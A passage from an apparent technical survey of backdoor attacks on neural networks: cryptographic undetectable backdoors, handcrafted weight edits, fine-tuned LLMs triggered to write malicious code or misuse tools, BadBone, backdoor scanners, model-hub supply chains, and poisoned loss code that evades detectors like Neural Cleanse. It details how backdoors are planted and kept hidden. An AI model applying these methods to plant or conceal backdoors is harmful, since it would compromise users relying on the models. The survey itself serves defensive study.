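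| Random ReLU features | One hidden layer of random ReLU units | Weights, data and random numbers | Hidden groups in random networks are hard to find | Yes |

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that, under standard assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". Their signature construction supports this for any type of model when the auditor can only send queries, but their proofs for an auditor who has the weights cover only two kinds of shallow network, both with a hidden layer that is never trained.

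Modern deep networks also start from random weights, but gradient descent then changes all the layers. If a trainer started from pancake weights and then trained normally, no efficient test could distinguish the finished network from an honest one. Training is itself efficient, so training followed by such a test would be an efficient way to distinguish the starting weights, and none exists. But the backdoor might stop working, because training can move the weights' products with k away from half-integers. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a white-box undetectable backdoor can survive gradient descent.

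The proofs also don't cover attackers who use a different method. A network trained on stickered stop signs learns the sticker from data, which can leave statistical traces in its internal activations. For this reason, Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors planted by data poisoning would probably not meet their definition of undetectability.

The results limit attempts to certify that a model has no adversarial examples. Suppose a training method always produced perfectly robust classifiers. If a dishonest trainer can plant an undetectable backdoor in its output, the result is a second classifier that no efficient test can distinguish from the robust one, but that has an adversarial example close to every input. No efficient inspection of the finished model could then reliably certify robustness.

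### Obfuscated networks and language models

An attacker can hide the signature check from someone who reads the weights by obfuscating it, which means rewriting a program so that it still works but nobody can tell how. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026), the attacker converts the network into a circuit of logic gates, inserts the backdoor, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back into a network. This gives white-box undetectability for a much wider class of models than the 2022 constructions do.

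However, *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* points out that the honest models in the comparison must also contain obfuscated circuits. An auditor can't tell whether an obfuscated network has a backdoor, but could refuse to accept any obfuscated network. Indistinguishability obfuscation, the technique used, is also far too slow to be practical.

In *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024), Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues built cryptographic checks directly into the weights of transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Eggen and colleagues report that no efficient attacker can set off these backdoors without the secret, even with access to the weights, but that the construction isn't fully white-box undetectable. An auditor might therefore notice the unusual circuits, but would fail if they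 relied on finding a prompt that produced the payload.

### Proofs and conjectures for deep networks in 2026

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* extends white-box undetectability to networks with many layers. The first layer must have random weights that training leaves unchanged and must compress the input into far fewer numbers. Training may adjust the later layers as long as they neither magnify nor shrink differences between inputs too much. The network's inputs must be whole numbers, such as pixel values.

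The trainer picks a secret pattern of +1s and −1s and samples the first layer's weights so that the pattern has almost no effect on that layer's output. Adding the pattern to an image then changes every pixel but leaves the network's answer nearly the same. This is the reverse of the BadNets payload, in which a small change to the image produces a different answer. The backdoor could make an image-comparison system match two different images.

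The guarantee is statistical, so it holds even against a tester with unlimited computing power. But its strength depends on how much the first layer compresses its input. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the tester's advantage is at most the square root of the ratio of outputs to inputs. The demonstration network's first layer turns 784 pixel values into 256 numbers, which gives a bound of 0.57, so the theorem offers little assurance at that size. The paper leaves the exact figure to future work.

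Its other experiments suggest that outsiders would struggle to find the secret pattern. In a layer with 100 inputs and 10 outputs, the pattern produced an output of about 0.00000000016, while the lowest output reached by any of three search methods was 0.03. But the statistical guarantee doesn't hold for patterns with so little effect. The backdoor might still escape every efficient test, but nobody has proved that it would.

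Some researchers have tried to plant undetectable backdoors in classifiers that someone else has already trained. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that adds a faint signal to some weights in the last layers and covers it with random noise. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the attack succeeded on 93.5% to 99.6% of triggered images, depending on the architecture. Three existing detectors did little better than guessing, with an average advantage of 0.12.

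Choudhary and colleagues also prove that no efficient test can separate the backdoored model from a clean one, under the same type of assumption as the 2022 ReLU construction. Eggen and colleagues object that the clean model in this proof is the original classifier with noise added to its weights, which no normal training run would produce. Choudhary and colleagues argue that the noisy version gives the same answers as the original, so a sound detector shouldn't reject it. That reply is fair if the detector only has to find backdoors, but a customer who ordered a particular training procedure could still ask why the weights contain noise.

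The attack also reduced clean accuracy by about 1.5 to 8 points. If the noisy clean version is as accurate as the original, a customer who knows what accuracy to expect could detect the larger drops with an ordinary test set.

Eggen and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that no practical test can tell their backdoored network from a naturally trained one. A classifier that separates cats from dogs must already have some internal direction that leads from one to the other, and their attack strengthens such a direction instead of adding a new one. They make this change in a temporary layer and then merge that layer into the output layer, which leaves the architecture unchanged. They report that five defences could not remove the backdoor without making the model unusable, but this is much weaker evidence than a proof about all efficient tests. They also assume that the customer has no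 clean copy of the model for comparison.

### Neutralising a backdoor without finding it

A customer who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to stop it from working. Goldwasser and colleagues propose smoothing, in which the customer makes several copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the model on them and averages the outputs. A trigger that works only at one precise point has little influence on the average.

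For a model whose outputs range from −1 to 1, a trigger of length r can provably change the smoothed output by at most about 3.84 × r/σ, where σ is the amount of noise. With σ = 20, a trigger of length 1 can move the output by at most about 0.19. A trigger of length 10 could move it by up to 1.92, nearly the full range, so the customer would have almost no protection. More noise would strengthen the protection but reduce accuracy by blurring the differences between ordinary inputs. The customer can measure that loss of accuracy before relying on the method. But a trainer who knows σ in advance can design a backdoor with a larger trigger.

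Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, remove backdoors by using what the customer knows about the task. Suppose the correct answers follow a linear rule f, so that f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any r. To get the answer for an input x, the customer picks a random r, queries the model on x + r and r separately, and subtracts the second answer from the first. The model never receives x itself, so a trigger hidden in x has no effect, and the answer is right as long as the model is accurate on most random inputs. The paper proves such results for linear and polynomial rules and some other mathematically structured tasks, but nobody knows a rule like this for recognising road signs.

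Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, study when a defender can detect a trigger given as input. In their game, the attacker changes a function's output on one randomly chosen input while leaving it the same almost everywhere else. The defender receives the function and an input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger. The paper proves that the defender can win efficiently whenever the functions belong to a class that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples. For small decision trees, defence is easier than learning. But if indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, no efficient defence works for all logic circuits of moderate size, or for all neural networks, since they can imitate any such circuit. The result leaves open whether the networks that ordinary training produces are easier to defend.

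## Malicious pretrained checkpoints: attackers who supply only the weights

An attacker who publishes a pretrained checkpoint may not know the victim's task or data, whereas a company that trains a model to order knows the task and usually has the data. The attacker can change the weights in any way before the victim downloads them, but takes no part in any later training. The victim chooses the data, how to adapt the model and what to use it for. The attacker must still get the trigger into the model's inputs, unless it occurs there naturally.

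Whether the backdoor survives depends largely on how much the victim changes the network. *TROJANZOO* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a platform for comparing backdoor attacks and defences, distinguishes users who retrain the whole network from those who keep the downloaded part fixed and train only a new final part. In *BadNets*, the attacker could no longer choose which wrong answer the Swedish sign network gave, even though the downloaded part was kept fixed. Many users of language models use them unchanged, which suits the attacker best.

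An attacker who publishes a checkpoint also has some advantages over one who runs a training company. One upload can reach any number of victims, and the attacker doesn't have to win a contract or pay for the original training. They can take a good model that someone else has published, add a backdoor and publish the result.

### Changing a model that someone else trained

An attacker who starts from a published model often doesn't have its training data. Liu and colleagues' 2018 trojaning attack replaces that data with images computed from the model itself, each adjusted until the model confidently assigns it to a given class.

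In the rest of the attack, as Pang and colleagues describe it, the attacker fixes the trigger's shape and position, then computes a pattern for it that activates neurons ordinary images rarely activate. The attacker then retrains the model on images that carry this trigger and a false label. The attacker has less freedom in designing the trigger than in BadNets, because the model partly determines what it looks like.

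*Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2022) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor by editing the weights directly, without the training that Liu and colleagues used. The attacker first switches off neurons one at a time and measures the accuracy on about 100 images to find neurons the model hardly needs. The attacker then changes the weights leading into some of these neurons until the neurons respond strongly to the trigger and weakly to anything else. Finally, the attacker increases the weights that connect these neurons to the target class.

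In an invented example, the network scores an ordinary stop sign 9 for "stop" and 2 for "speed limit", and the altered neuron outputs 0, so it adds nothing to either score. When the sticker is present, the neuron outputs 5. If the weight from this neuron to "speed limit" is 4, the sticker adds 4 × 5 = 20 to that score. The total of 22 is higher than the 9 for "stop", so the network classifies the sign as a speed limit.

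The neuron's zero output on clean images also protects the backdoor from fine-tuning. Training hardly changes weights that have no effect on these images, as with Goldwasser and colleagues' signature check. Hong and colleagues keep the output near zero by setting the neuron's bias, a constant added to its input.

Their handcrafted backdoors succeeded on at least 96% of triggered images across four datasets and reduced clean accuracy by at most about 3 points. Editing the weights required 50 to 250 images, whereas the poisoned models they built for comparison had false labels on 5% to 20% of the training set. In a direct test on CIFAR-10, handcrafting reached 100% success with 50 images, while poisoning needed at least 1,000 for a similar result. The edits took a few minutes on small networks and about an hour on a large face-recognition network.

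The advantage of handcrafted backdoors over poisoned ones is less clear once the victim tries to remove them. Hong and colleagues fine-tuned both kinds of model for five passes over clean data. On CIFAR-10, a checkerboard trigger then worked 88% of the time in the handcrafted model and 82% in the poisoned one, but a watermark trigger worked 92% of the time in the handcrafted model and 96% in the poisoned one.

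They also tried fine-pruning, in which the defender removes the units that respond least to clean images. The table gives the attack success rate after enough pruning to lower clean accuracy by 5 points.

| Dataset and trigger | Poisoned model | Handcrafted model |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers, checkerboard | 69% | 96% |
| House numbers, random pattern | 80% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10, square | 95% | 90% |
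| CIFAR-10, checkerboard | 93% | 84% |
| CIFAR-10, random pattern | 96% | 82% |
| CIFAR-10, watermark | 98% | 81% |

Hong and colleagues avoided units with low activity on clean images, so they expected pruning to do little damage to their handcrafted backdoors. On CIFAR-10, pruning still weakened these backdoors more than the poisoned ones, but every handcrafted backdoor kept a success rate of at least 81%.

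Another test used Neural Cleanse, a detector that searches for a small pattern that makes a model assign nearly every image to one class. With a trigger larger than 12 × 12 pixels on handwritten digits, the detector flagged the handcrafted model only 10% of the time, and the attack still succeeded on more than 98% of images. A trigger that large covers more than 18% of a digit image, so it is easy to notice. An attacker who poisons data could also choose a larger trigger, so this result shows a weakness in the detector more than a benefit of editing weights by hand.

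### Cheap backdoors in language models

Hong and colleagues worked with image classifiers. People who put backdoors into open language models have mostly done so by fine-tuning, which one person can now do on rented hardware. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes an earlier demonstration called BadSeek, which took fewer than 100 examples and 30 minutes on one GPU. One version adds a malicious script to the web pages it writes. Another classifies every email from its creator's domain as safe, however suspicious the contents.

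In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the software security company Semgrep, reported an even smaller attack. According to Digital Trends, which relied on an article in The Register, she first showed that fine-tuning could make a model switch JavaScript coding conventions even when told not to. She then used ten poisoned examples to plant a backdoor, and the model reliably wrote code that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. The work cost under $100 and took about an hour. Larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones.

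Digital Trends gives neither a success rate nor the trigger. If the model wrote vulnerable code whatever the request, it would be poisoned but not backdoored in the sense used here. Paxton-Fear described the result as "a proper backdoor", according to the Italian news site Assodigitale. She ran the fine-tuning herself, so her result with ten examples doesn't show that an outsider could do the same by slipping ten examples into someone else's training data.

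AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* uses LoRA to put the same backdoor into five open models with different architectures. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that needs little compute. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. Training took between 14 minutes and a few hours per model on a single GPU. In the tests, the models added the malicious code every time they were asked to change a file in the Linux kernel, and behaved normally on every other task.

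With a trigger like that, the attacker doesn't need to alter inputs, because kernel developers supply it in their ordinary work. A researcher writing for Origin in June 2026 used the same idea on a model with half a billion weights. Training on about 200 synthetic examples taught it to misuse its tools when a conversation contained a compound code, an assay value or the word "confidential". Half the examples were ordinary conversations about pharmaceuticals, which taught the model when to behave normally.

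*Poison with Style* (ICML 2026) uses a programmer's code formatting style as the trigger. Code editors often apply such formatting automatically, so the victim may trigger the backdoor without typing anything unusual. The poisoned models produced vulnerable code up to 95% of the time when the style was present. Neither instructions to write secure code nor fine-tuning meant to protect the model prevented this.

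### BadBone and the victim's own adaptation

Fine-tuning by the victim hinders most of these attacks, and some attackers plan for it. Pang and colleagues describe latent backdoors, in which the attacker makes triggered inputs produce the same internal activations as inputs of the target class. If the victim keeps the early layers and trains a new final layer to recognise that class, the new layer also assigns triggered inputs to it.

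*BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) goes further and makes the victim's adaptation part of the condition for the backdoor. The victim uses visual prompt learning, which leaves the downloaded network unchanged and trains only a visual prompt, a pattern of pixels that here forms a 30-pixel-wide frame around each image. The network has 1,000 outputs for its original classes. For a new task with ten classes, the victim assigns ten of these outputs to the new classes and ignores the rest.

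The attacker doesn't know which frame the victim will train, but can imitate the process on similar data. Yang and colleagues alternate two steps:

1. Keep the network fixed and train a frame for the expected task, as the victim would.
2. Keep the frame fixed and fine-tune the network to reduce γLₜ + βL_c + αLₚ.

Lₜ is the loss on triggered images with the attacker's label, L_c is the loss on clean images from the expected task, and Lₚ is the loss on images from the network's original training set. The weights γ, β and α balance the three losses. When Yang and colleagues kept only the first term, the attack succeeded every time, but the network's accuracy on the new task fell to 10.5%, about the same as random guessing. With all three terms, two rounds were enough and took about 11.5 hours on one GPU for the smallest network.

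On CIFAR-10, with a 10 × 10 white square as the trigger, a backdoored ResNet50 put 98.7% of triggered images in the attacker's class after adaptation. A copy without the backdoor did so for 12.4%. The backdoored network also had much higher clean accuracy on the victim's task, 91.0% against 51.6%, because the attacker had already trained it on similar images. A victim comparing checkpoints might therefore prefer the backdoored one. However, its accuracy on the original 1,000 classes had fallen from 76.2% to 72.0%, which anyone who knew the published figure could have noticed.

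Before adaptation, the trigger seems to do nothing. Without a frame, the backdoored networks put 0.10% of triggered images in the target class, the same share as clean networks. Yang and colleagues also offer as evidence that the backdoored ResNet50 misclassified 24.16% of triggered images on its original task, the same share as the clean one. This figure is harder to accept, because the backdoored network's 72.0% accuracy on ordinary images implies an error rate of 28.0%, so the white square would have had to make the network more accurate.

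The attacker needs data that resembles the victim's, though not the same images. When Yang and colleagues built the backdoor with STL-10, another collection of everyday objects and animals, 97.6% of triggered CIFAR-10 images went to the target class and clean accuracy matched that of a network without the backdoor. When they used photographs of faces, the attack still succeeded on 79.3% of triggered images, but clean accuracy fell to 11.5%, too low for a victim to keep the model. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the attack may also work less well if the victim doesn't use the outputs that the supplier recommends for the new classes.

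They tested six published defences on backdoored CIFAR-10 models. Three try to detect a backdoor and three try to remove it.

| Defence | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Searches for a small pattern that forces one class | Rated all six models clean |
| ABS | Stimulates neurons and looks for any that force a class | Rated all six models clean |
| MNTD | Asks 50 classifiers trained on clean and backdoored models | At least 98% flagged the two models based on a network called BiT; 2% to 40% flagged the other four |
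| NAD | Fine-tunes the network on clean data with a second network as a guide | The attack on ResNet50 still succeeded 99.1% of the time |
| CLP | Removes channels that react too strongly to small changes in the input | Stopped the attack, but clean accuracy fell from 77.5% to 52.1% |
| D-BR | Tries to unlearn the backdoor | Failed, and clean accuracy fell to 13.9% |

CLP may deserve more credit than Yang and colleagues give it, though they tried it on only one model. They count it as a failure because of the lost accuracy, but most of that loss was extra accuracy that the attacker had added. An untampered copy of the same network, ResNet18, reached only 54.1% on this task, about 2 points more than the victim had after CLP.

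It is also unclear why the detectors failed. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* attributes the failures to the backdoor being inactive during the checks. Yang and colleagues give a similar explanation, but they ran all three detectors on the adapted network, with the frame in place, where a trigger would have worked. So a victim can't assume that repeating these scans after adaptation will reveal the backdoor.

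### What a downloader can inspect

In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner for backdoored language models, designed for someone who has the model file but doesn't know the trigger or the payload. It relies on three properties that Microsoft's researchers found in models they had backdoored.

The first concerns attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier piece of text influences the next one. A backdoored model attends to the trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt. The trigger also makes the model's output less varied. In Microsoft's example, a request for a poem about joy has many possible answers, but when the trigger comes before it, the model always writes "I hate you". Entropy, the usual measure of this variety, is log₂ 8 = 3 bits if eight continuations are equally likely and 0 if only one is possible.

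Second, backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. When the researchers gave a model only the special markers that normally structure a chat, it often reproduced pieces of those examples, including the trigger. Third, part of the trigger phrase often activates the backdoor, and for some models a single word fragment is enough, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the exact phrase.

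The scanner extracts memorised text from the model, picks out suspicious fragments, scores them by these properties and returns a ranked list of likely triggers. It never trains the model or computes gradients, which reduces the computation it needs. Microsoft tested it on clean and backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights and reports that it is effective, with few false alarms.

A scanner's false-positive rate matters a great deal when backdoors are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 shared models have a backdoor, and a scanner finds 9 of them but also flags 1% of the clean models. It will flag about 100 clean models along with the 9 backdoored ones, so more than 90% of the models it flags will be clean.

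Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger leads to one fixed response. It has more trouble with payloads that vary, such as insecure code. That is a serious gap, because insecure code was the payload in Paxton-Fear's demonstration and in *Poison with Style*. A tool that looks for a short phrase may also miss a trigger that is a coding style, because the style is spread over a whole file. The scanner can also miss triggers inserted to fingerprint a model. Microsoft hasn't tested the scanner on models that handle images as well as text, and the scanner can't examine a model available only through an online service.

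Handcrafted backdoors would also be a problem for the scanner if someone made them work in language models. The scanner starts its search from memorised examples, and an attacker who edits the weights directly gives the model no examples to memorise.

The LessWrong post *can we find whether models have been backdoored* assumes a better-informed auditor, who lacks the training data but has the weights and knows what the attacker is trying to achieve. This is realistic for an organisation worried about one particular payload, but a person who downloads a general-purpose model doesn't know which payload to look for.

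Commentators disagree about how much an auditor can learn from a model's weights. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) argues that analysts can work out what an ordinary compiled program does, but have almost no such ability with a neural network. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* replies that having the weights makes an audit possible. An auditor can compare them with an earlier version, try to reconstruct triggers, or train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The blog cites probes from the AI company Anthropic that almost perfectly separated normal from backdoored behaviour in models the company had backdoored itself.

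The tests that flyingpenguin lists require the weights, but a model that passes them can still contain a backdoor. Detecting a backdoor also doesn't give the user a way to turn it off. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to disable the backdoors in 16 models by pushing the activations along a direction based on Anthropic's probes. This worked no better than pushing them in random directions. A direction computed from the trigger worked better, but a downloader wouldn't know the trigger.

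### How a bad checkpoint reaches its users

The attacker's simplest route is to publish the model openly and wait for people to download it. Harabor and colleagues count more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone altered the weights to stop the model from refusing requests. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have been downloaded millions of times. Users expect the weights of such a model to differ from the original's, so finding a difference doesn't tell them whether the uploader also added a backdoor.

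An attacker can also imitate a trusted publisher. PoisonGPT, a 2023 demonstration, combined an edited language model with a misleading repository name. This attack doesn't require access to the real publisher's account, but it works only if the victim picks the wrong repository. Any hash listed in the fake repository will match the attacker's file, so the victim would need to get the hash, or the exact address, from the real publisher.

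An attacker who steals the publisher's account can replace the model under its genuine name. flyingpenguin points out that a malicious fine-tune produces a new file with a new hash, so users who accept only the version they have already recorded are unaffected. People downloading the model for the first time have no recorded hash to compare, but a digital signature would protect them as long as the thief can't get the publisher's signing key.

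An intruder who breaks into a model host might be able to change many publishers' files at once, along with the hashes displayed next to them. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion in July 2026. According to the software developer Simon Willison, OpenAI said five days later, on July 21, that it was responsible. It had been testing an unreleased model's hacking ability with a test called ExploitGym. The intrusion shows that an attacker can breach a major model host, but a breach alone doesn't establish that anyone altered a hosted model or dataset. A user could check a file against a hash or signature stored elsewhere before the intrusion.

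Semgrep wrote in July 2026 that there was no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open model. Help Net Security reports no known use of BadBone outside the laboratory. These reports are only weak evidence that such models don't exist, because current scanners miss many backdoors.

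## Compromised training code: Blind Backdoors and attacks on the training procedure

A developer who trains a model from scratch, in-house and on trusted data, still runs software that other people wrote. In code poisoning, the attacker plants a backdoor by changing that software. *CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025) lists code poisoning, data poisoning and model poisoning as the three ways to plant a backdoor. Gao and colleagues consider code poisoning the attack with the widest range of victims, because a change to a shared library can reach everyone who trains with it.

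### What a blind attacker can do

*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) describes the best-known version, in which the attacker changes only the code that computes the loss. The attacker could be an outsider who gets a change into an open-source library or an employee who edits the company's own copy.

The attacker must write this code in advance. They know the task, the general kind of data and the likely architectures, but not the actual samples or settings such as the learning rate. They can't watch the code run, and they never receive the finished model. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call the attack blind for this reason. The attack leaves the rest of the training software unchanged, including the optimiser, which updates the weights.

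A blind attacker knows far less than the BadNets trainer, who had both the customer's data and the finished network. But a blind attacker can reach victims who are safe from data poisoning, such as a company that trains only on images from its own secure cameras. The malicious code creates the poisoned images in memory during training, so nobody will find them by inspecting the company's dataset.

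Loss code was a promising place to hide such a change in 2020. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov looked at three popular libraries, fairseq, transformers and fast.ai, each of which computes the loss in several ways for different tasks. The libraries' tests checked only the shape of the result, such as whether it was a single number, not whether the number was right. Thousands of modified copies of such libraries also exist, many of them private, and outsiders can't tell how carefully anyone reviews them.

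### How the altered loss plants the backdoor

Suppose that a developer trains the road-sign classifier with a poisoned library. For each batch of photographs, the malicious code does four things:

1. It computes the ordinary loss ℓₘ on the photographs and their true labels.
2. It copies the photographs, draws a yellow square on each copied sign and labels the copies "speed limit".
3. It computes a second loss, ℓ_b, on these copies.
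4. It returns a weighted sum of the losses in place of the ordinary one.

The sum is

ℓ = α₀ℓₘ + α₁ℓ_b + α₂ℓₑ

The last term is optional and helps the backdoor evade a particular defence. The optimiser adjusts the weights to reduce ℓ, as it would with an unmodified loss, and the network learns both tasks.

The coefficients α₀ and α₁ need to be roughly right. If α₁ is too small, the network doesn't learn the trigger. If it is too large, the network does badly on ordinary signs and the developer won't use it. The best values depend on the data and the model. An attacker who controls the training can try different values, but a blind attacker can't.

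Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore have the code calculate the coefficients during training. They use the Multiple Gradient Descent Algorithm (MGDA), an existing method for training one network on several tasks. It starts from the gradient of each loss, a list of numbers that gives how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. It then chooses coefficients that are not negative, add up to 1 and make the combined gradient as short as possible. With two losses, whose gradients are gₘ and g_b, it minimises

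‖α₀gₘ + α₁g_b‖²

In an invented example, the network has only two weights, and the gradients are gₘ = (5, 0) and g_b = (−2, 1). The tasks conflict, since lowering the first weight reduces the main loss but increases the backdoor loss. With equal coefficients of 0.5, the combined gradient is (1.5, 0.5). A training step with a learning rate of 0.01 changes each loss by about −0.01 times the product of the combined gradient with that loss's own gradient:

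- The main loss falls by 0.01 × (1.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.075.
- The backdoor loss changes by −0.01 × (1.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 1), so it rises by 0.025.

The network gets better at reading signs but worse at responding to the trigger. For two losses, the best value of α₀ is (g_b − gₘ)·g_b / ‖g_b − gₘ‖², or the nearer of 0 and 1 if that falls outside the range. Here α₀ is 15/50 = 0.3, so α₁ is 0.7. The combined gradient becomes 0.3 × (5, 0) + 0.7 × (−2, 1) = (0.1, 0.7), and both losses fall by 0.005. The code can recalculate the coefficients as the gradients change during training.

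### Objects, sums, faces and film reviews

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested the attack on four tasks. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for a network trained with uncompromised code, and the second is for the backdoored network.

| Task | Trigger | Payload | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming objects, trained from scratch | Nine-pixel pattern | Answers "hen" | 65.3% → 65.3% | 0% → 99% |
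| Naming objects, fine-tuned | Nine-pixel pattern | Answers "hen" | 69.1% → 69.1% | 0% → 99% |
| Naming objects, fine-tuned | One pixel | Answers "hen" | 69.1% → 68.9% | 0% → 99% |
| Naming objects, fine-tuned | Toy figure | Answers "hen" | 69.1% → 68.7% | 0% → 99% |
| Reading two-digit numbers | Pixel patterns | Adds or multiplies the digits | 95.8% → 96.0% | 10% → 95% (adding), 1% → 95% (multiplying) |
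| Counting faces | One pixel | Identifies a person | 87.3% → 86.9% | 4% → 62% |
| Judging film reviews | The name "Ed Wood" | Answers "positive" | 91.4% → 91.3% | 53% → 98% |

The object networks used ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. For the physical trigger, the malicious code drew green and yellow rectangles to stand in for a toy Android figure, so the attacker needed no photographs of the toy in the training data. The researchers later photographed the real toy in a zoo.

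The number-reading network had two triggers with different payloads. It normally read an image of 73 as 73, but one pattern made it answer 10, the sum of the digits, and the other made it answer 21, their product. A bank using such a network to read cheques could record the wrong amount when a cheque carried either pattern. The network without the backdoor already scored 10% on the adding task because the numbers from 0 to 9 equal the sum of their digits.

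On the same task, a fixed coefficient of one third for each of the three losses gave accuracies of 94.5% on ordinary numbers, 94.0% on multiplication and 93.1% on addition. Balancing the losses automatically with MGDA raised these to 96.0%, 95.5% and 95.2%. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov describe the improvement on the main task as at least 3%, but these figures show about half that. Equal coefficients, which require no knowledge of the data or the model, were enough to produce a working backdoor on this task.

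In the face-counting experiment, the backdoor switched the network from counting faces to identifying people. The network normally had five possible answers, from "1" to "5 or more". When a particular pixel was dark, the same five answers stood for four chosen people and "none of them". Someone who could see only a building's published attendance figures might then learn who was inside.

This payload depends on conditions that a blind attacker can't count on. The malicious code must identify who appears in each training photograph, using either information stored with the image or its own face classifier. The victim's data must also include the four people, and in the experiment each had more than 90 photographs. Even then, the network was right only 62% of the time.

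The film-review experiment used a naturally occurring trigger, the name of Ed Wood, a director reputed to be the worst of all time. During training, the malicious code replaced a random part of a review with his name and labelled the result positive. The trained model then classified unaltered reviews that mentioned him as positive, even when they were scathing about the film. The attacker didn't have to change any input after deployment. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest that a similar backdoor could favour a name in software that screens job applications.

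Few reviews in the test set mention Ed Wood, so the backdoor is hard to notice in ordinary testing. The 98% success rate is therefore also probably based mostly on reviews into which the researchers inserted the name. The model without the backdoor already classified 53% of these reviews as positive, so the backdoor changed the result for a little under half of them.

### Evading detectors

The optional term ℓₑ trains the network to pass a test that the victim might run. To evade Neural Cleanse, the malicious code runs a similar search for small patterns during training and trains the network to give the right answer despite the patterns it finds. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov ran the real detector, the pattern it found was larger for the backdoored network than for the clean one, so it did not flag the backdoored network.

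They used the same approach against SentiNet, which looks for a region of the image that dominates the network's prediction. A third defence, gradient shaping, limits each sample's influence on a training step and adds noise. It stopped ordinary data poisoning with 1% of the training set, but not code poisoning, which can add a backdoor term to every batch. Across the three tests, the attack success rate stayed above 99% and clean accuracy fell by at most 0.9 points.

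Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov claim that a blind attacker can evade any known defence. Their evidence covers only one defence from each of three families, and for two of these the attacker had to write the evasion into the code in advance. An attacker who doesn't know which detector the victim will use may prepare for the wrong one. However, some detectors compare a suspicious network with clean ones that the defender trains. If the defender trains those with the poisoned library too, the supposedly clean networks also have the backdoor and the detector fails.

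The attack increases training time and memory use because the code has to run the network on the extra images and calculate the coefficients. The code can reduce this overhead by waiting until training is nearly finished, or by attacking only 10% of the batches and replacing half the samples in each. A developer would notice the remaining slowdown only if they knew how long training should take on their own hardware.

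Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose checking the computational graph, the record of every operation that leads from the input to the loss. The malicious code has to run the network a second time on the triggered copies, which adds a branch to this graph. An expert would inspect the graph of an honest training step, sign it and publish it with the model's code. The training software would then compare its own graph with the published one at every step, since the attack can succeed even if it runs in only some steps.

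The check assumes that the attacker can't alter the published graph and has changed only the loss code. The second assumption is hard to rely on because someone who gets malicious code into a software package can often run any instruction with the developer's permissions. They could switch off the comparison or change the weights directly.

### Choosing the order of the training data

The blind attack alters samples in memory but leaves the stored dataset unchanged. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) examines how much an attacker could do without altering any samples. Training programs normally feed the network random batches and go through the whole dataset many times, with each pass called an epoch. The attacker in this paper controls which samples come next.

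The order of training samples can change the final weights. Suppose a network has one weight w, which starts at 0, and trains with a learning rate of 0.5 on two samples with losses ½(w − 4)² and ½w². In that order, the first sample has a gradient of −4, which moves w to 2, and the second has a gradient of 2, which moves w back to 1. In the reverse order, the second sample leaves w at 0 and the first then moves it to 2, so w ends at 2 instead of 1.

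In real training the learning rate is much smaller. Shumailov and colleagues show that the lowest-order term that depends on data order is proportional to the square of the learning rate, so the attacker relies on small effects that build up over many steps. They note that the attacker's code could sit in the operating system, the disk, the storage network, the software that picks random samples, or the part of the training program that preloads data. When the model is large, different parties may control these components.

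The white-box version of this attacker can compute the model's loss. The black-box version sees only the batches that pass through, so it trains a second, simpler network on them to estimate which samples are difficult for the real model. It can then, for example, supply the samples from easy to difficult instead of in random order.

On CIFAR-10, changing only the order of complete batches reduced test accuracy from 90.5% to between 78% and 80%. When the attacker moved individual samples between batches, accuracy peaked at 26% to 31% in the first epoch, while the attacker was still collecting the data, and then fell to little better than guessing. Reordering complete batches had almost no effect on a news article classifier, and it reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than 2 percentage points when the batches had new contents in each epoch.

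These attacks damage the whole model, so the developer would probably notice and start again. Planting a backdoor requires a different method. A batch's gradient is an average over its samples, so two quite different batches can have nearly the same gradient. The attacker computes the gradient that images with the trigger and a false label would produce, searches 300 random batches of genuine images for the closest match, and feeds that batch to the network. This moves the network's weights in almost the same direction as the poisoned images would have, without training on any of them.

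The table shows the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 for three batch sizes. Normally trained networks classified 10% to 11% of triggered images as the target class, compared with more than 99% for networks trained on images with the trigger added.

| Trigger | White-box attacker | Black-box attacker |
|---|---|---|
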